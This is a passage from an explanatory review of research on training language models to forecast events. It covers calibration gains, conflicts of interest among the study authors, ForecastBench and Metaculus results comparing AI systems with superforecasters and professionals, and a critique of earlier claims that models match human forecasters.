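Finally, they tested OpenForecaster on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects). The model was better calibrated than the original Qwen3-8B on all three. Such a model could, for example, give fewer invented answers by answering "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

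The model may have learned to judge what it knows, or it may have learned only to state lower probabilities, which would help any model that starts out overconfident. Comparing how well the two models rank their right answers above their wrong ones would help distinguish these explanations. In the biology experiments by Igoe and colleagues, calibration carried over to a new domain, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones mostly did not.

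### Who wrote the studies and who has checked them

Four of the studies in the table come from Lightning Rod Labs, which sells a tool for generating training questions: *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, *Future-as-Label* and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Some have university co-authors, but the company benefits commercially if generated questions prove to be good training data. It has published the training data and trained model from *Future-as-Label* so others can test them, but the tool that wrote the questions is proprietary.

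Other groups have commercial interests too. Mantic enters forecasting tournaments with its own system. It used a training service sold by Thinking Machines, which also published Mantic's results. Chandak and colleagues work at research institutes in Tübingen and received free credits for the same service. Ye and colleagues are at Georgia Tech and Amazon.

Chandak and colleagues, Mantic, and Ye and colleagues used different models and questions from Lightning Rod Labs and also found the central result, that training a model on outcomes improves its forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec, and later Ye and colleagues, confirmed that standard-deviation normalisation makes the model's probabilities worse.

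Independent tests of finished models have given more mixed results. The *Future-as-Label* model beat the original Qwen3-32B on Dai and colleagues' main test but not on their Kalshi questions. The OpenForecaster recipe improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score on only one of Ye and colleagues' two tests. No other group in the table has repeated the comparison of the five scoring rules, the advantage of ReMax over GRPO or the trading profit. Only the company that reported the gain from DPO has repeated it, as a baseline in its next paper.

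### Where forecasters stand in late 2026

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a long record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from questions generated from databases and half from market questions. According to Epoch AI, the score runs from 0% to 100%, and an uninformed guess earns 50%. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led. They scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

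By July, superforecasters had lost their lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute, which runs the benchmark, notes that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

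Good Judgment, which sells its own superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the 2024 participants worked under severe time pressure and not in teams. It also notes that some models copy the market prices they receive. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* calculates that submitting the market price unchanged would score 70.93 on market questions, and 442 of 527 entries do significantly worse. Superforecasters score 4.67 points more than the unchanged market price, and Cassi's system scores 5.67 more. These scores are not comparable with those from April because the scale shifted. The superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months while their underlying result stayed the same.

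Metaculus has people and AI systems (bots) forecast the same questions at the same time, so comparing them needs no such adjustment. Its tournaments compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
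| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are not statistically significant, but one team could still have been better than the other. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives an interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for spring, which is consistent with a real lead for either team. In summer, professionals took the top four individual places, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots have caught up with a team of experts.

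Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to amateurs. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 they held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first, fourth and fifth. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such bots. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

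Ye and colleagues used FutureX questions from March to May 2026 to compare their trained model with larger ones. FutureX offers no comparison with experts here. All the models searched the same news archive under the same limits. Brier scores are on the summed scale.

| Model | FutureX: Brier score | Accuracy | Forecast-Dojo: Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.497 | 58.9% | 0.624 | 50.0% |
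| Kimi K2.5 | 0.514 | 57.5% | 0.663 | 48.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.528 | 57.9% | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.555 | 53.3% | 0.719 | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.556 | 57.1% | 0.653 | 48.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.612 | 51.3% | 0.731 | 41.6% |

Each Brier score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the top three scores are hard to tell apart. Training clearly moved a mid-sized model from last place to the leading group. But Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026, so matching it does not mean the trained model matches the best systems at the end of the year.

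The tournament results reveal little about training on outcomes, because the leading systems owe much of their success to other things. Cassi's system generates search queries, filters the news and combines forecasts from several models. Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup before the company had fine-tuned any model. Torchcast, which led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking on database questions in July, does use models it trained itself alongside commercial ones. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* describes a DeepSeek model, trained on outcomes, that won a few hundred dollars in Metaculus contests in March 2026. According to the essay, the model could not yet match the best systems of the kind described above.

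### What earlier claims of parity are worth

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* claims that its trained models matched GPT-4o, based only on the lack of a statistically significant difference. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the gap between the trained DeepSeek model and GPT-4o that extends about 0.012 to either side. A real gap of that size would be almost as large as the whole 0.015 gain from training.

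GPT-4o was also a modest baseline. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench, found that leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median forecast of the general public. The claim about o1 has stronger statistical support, although it compares seven combined forecasts from the trained model with o1's. Both results still show that training can make up for a large difference in model size, but they are out of date as measures of forecasting ability by the standards of late 2026.

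Claims that models forecast as well as people also have a poor record. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the crowd. The system was ahead only after Platt scaling, which nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts, and scored 0.0999 without it. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result, and later news may have leaked into the search results. A lead of 0.0018 on 177 questions is also too small to distinguish from luck.

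Mantic's claim to match Gemini 3 Pro is more recent. It is also more informative, because the trained model started well behind and also improved a combination of leading models. But the claim compares the trained model only with other models. Mantic tested it on questions from the Q2 2025 tournament. Metaculus reported that the professionals in that tournament beat the best bots of the time by 20 points per question, but Thinking Machines does not compare the trained model with those professionals.
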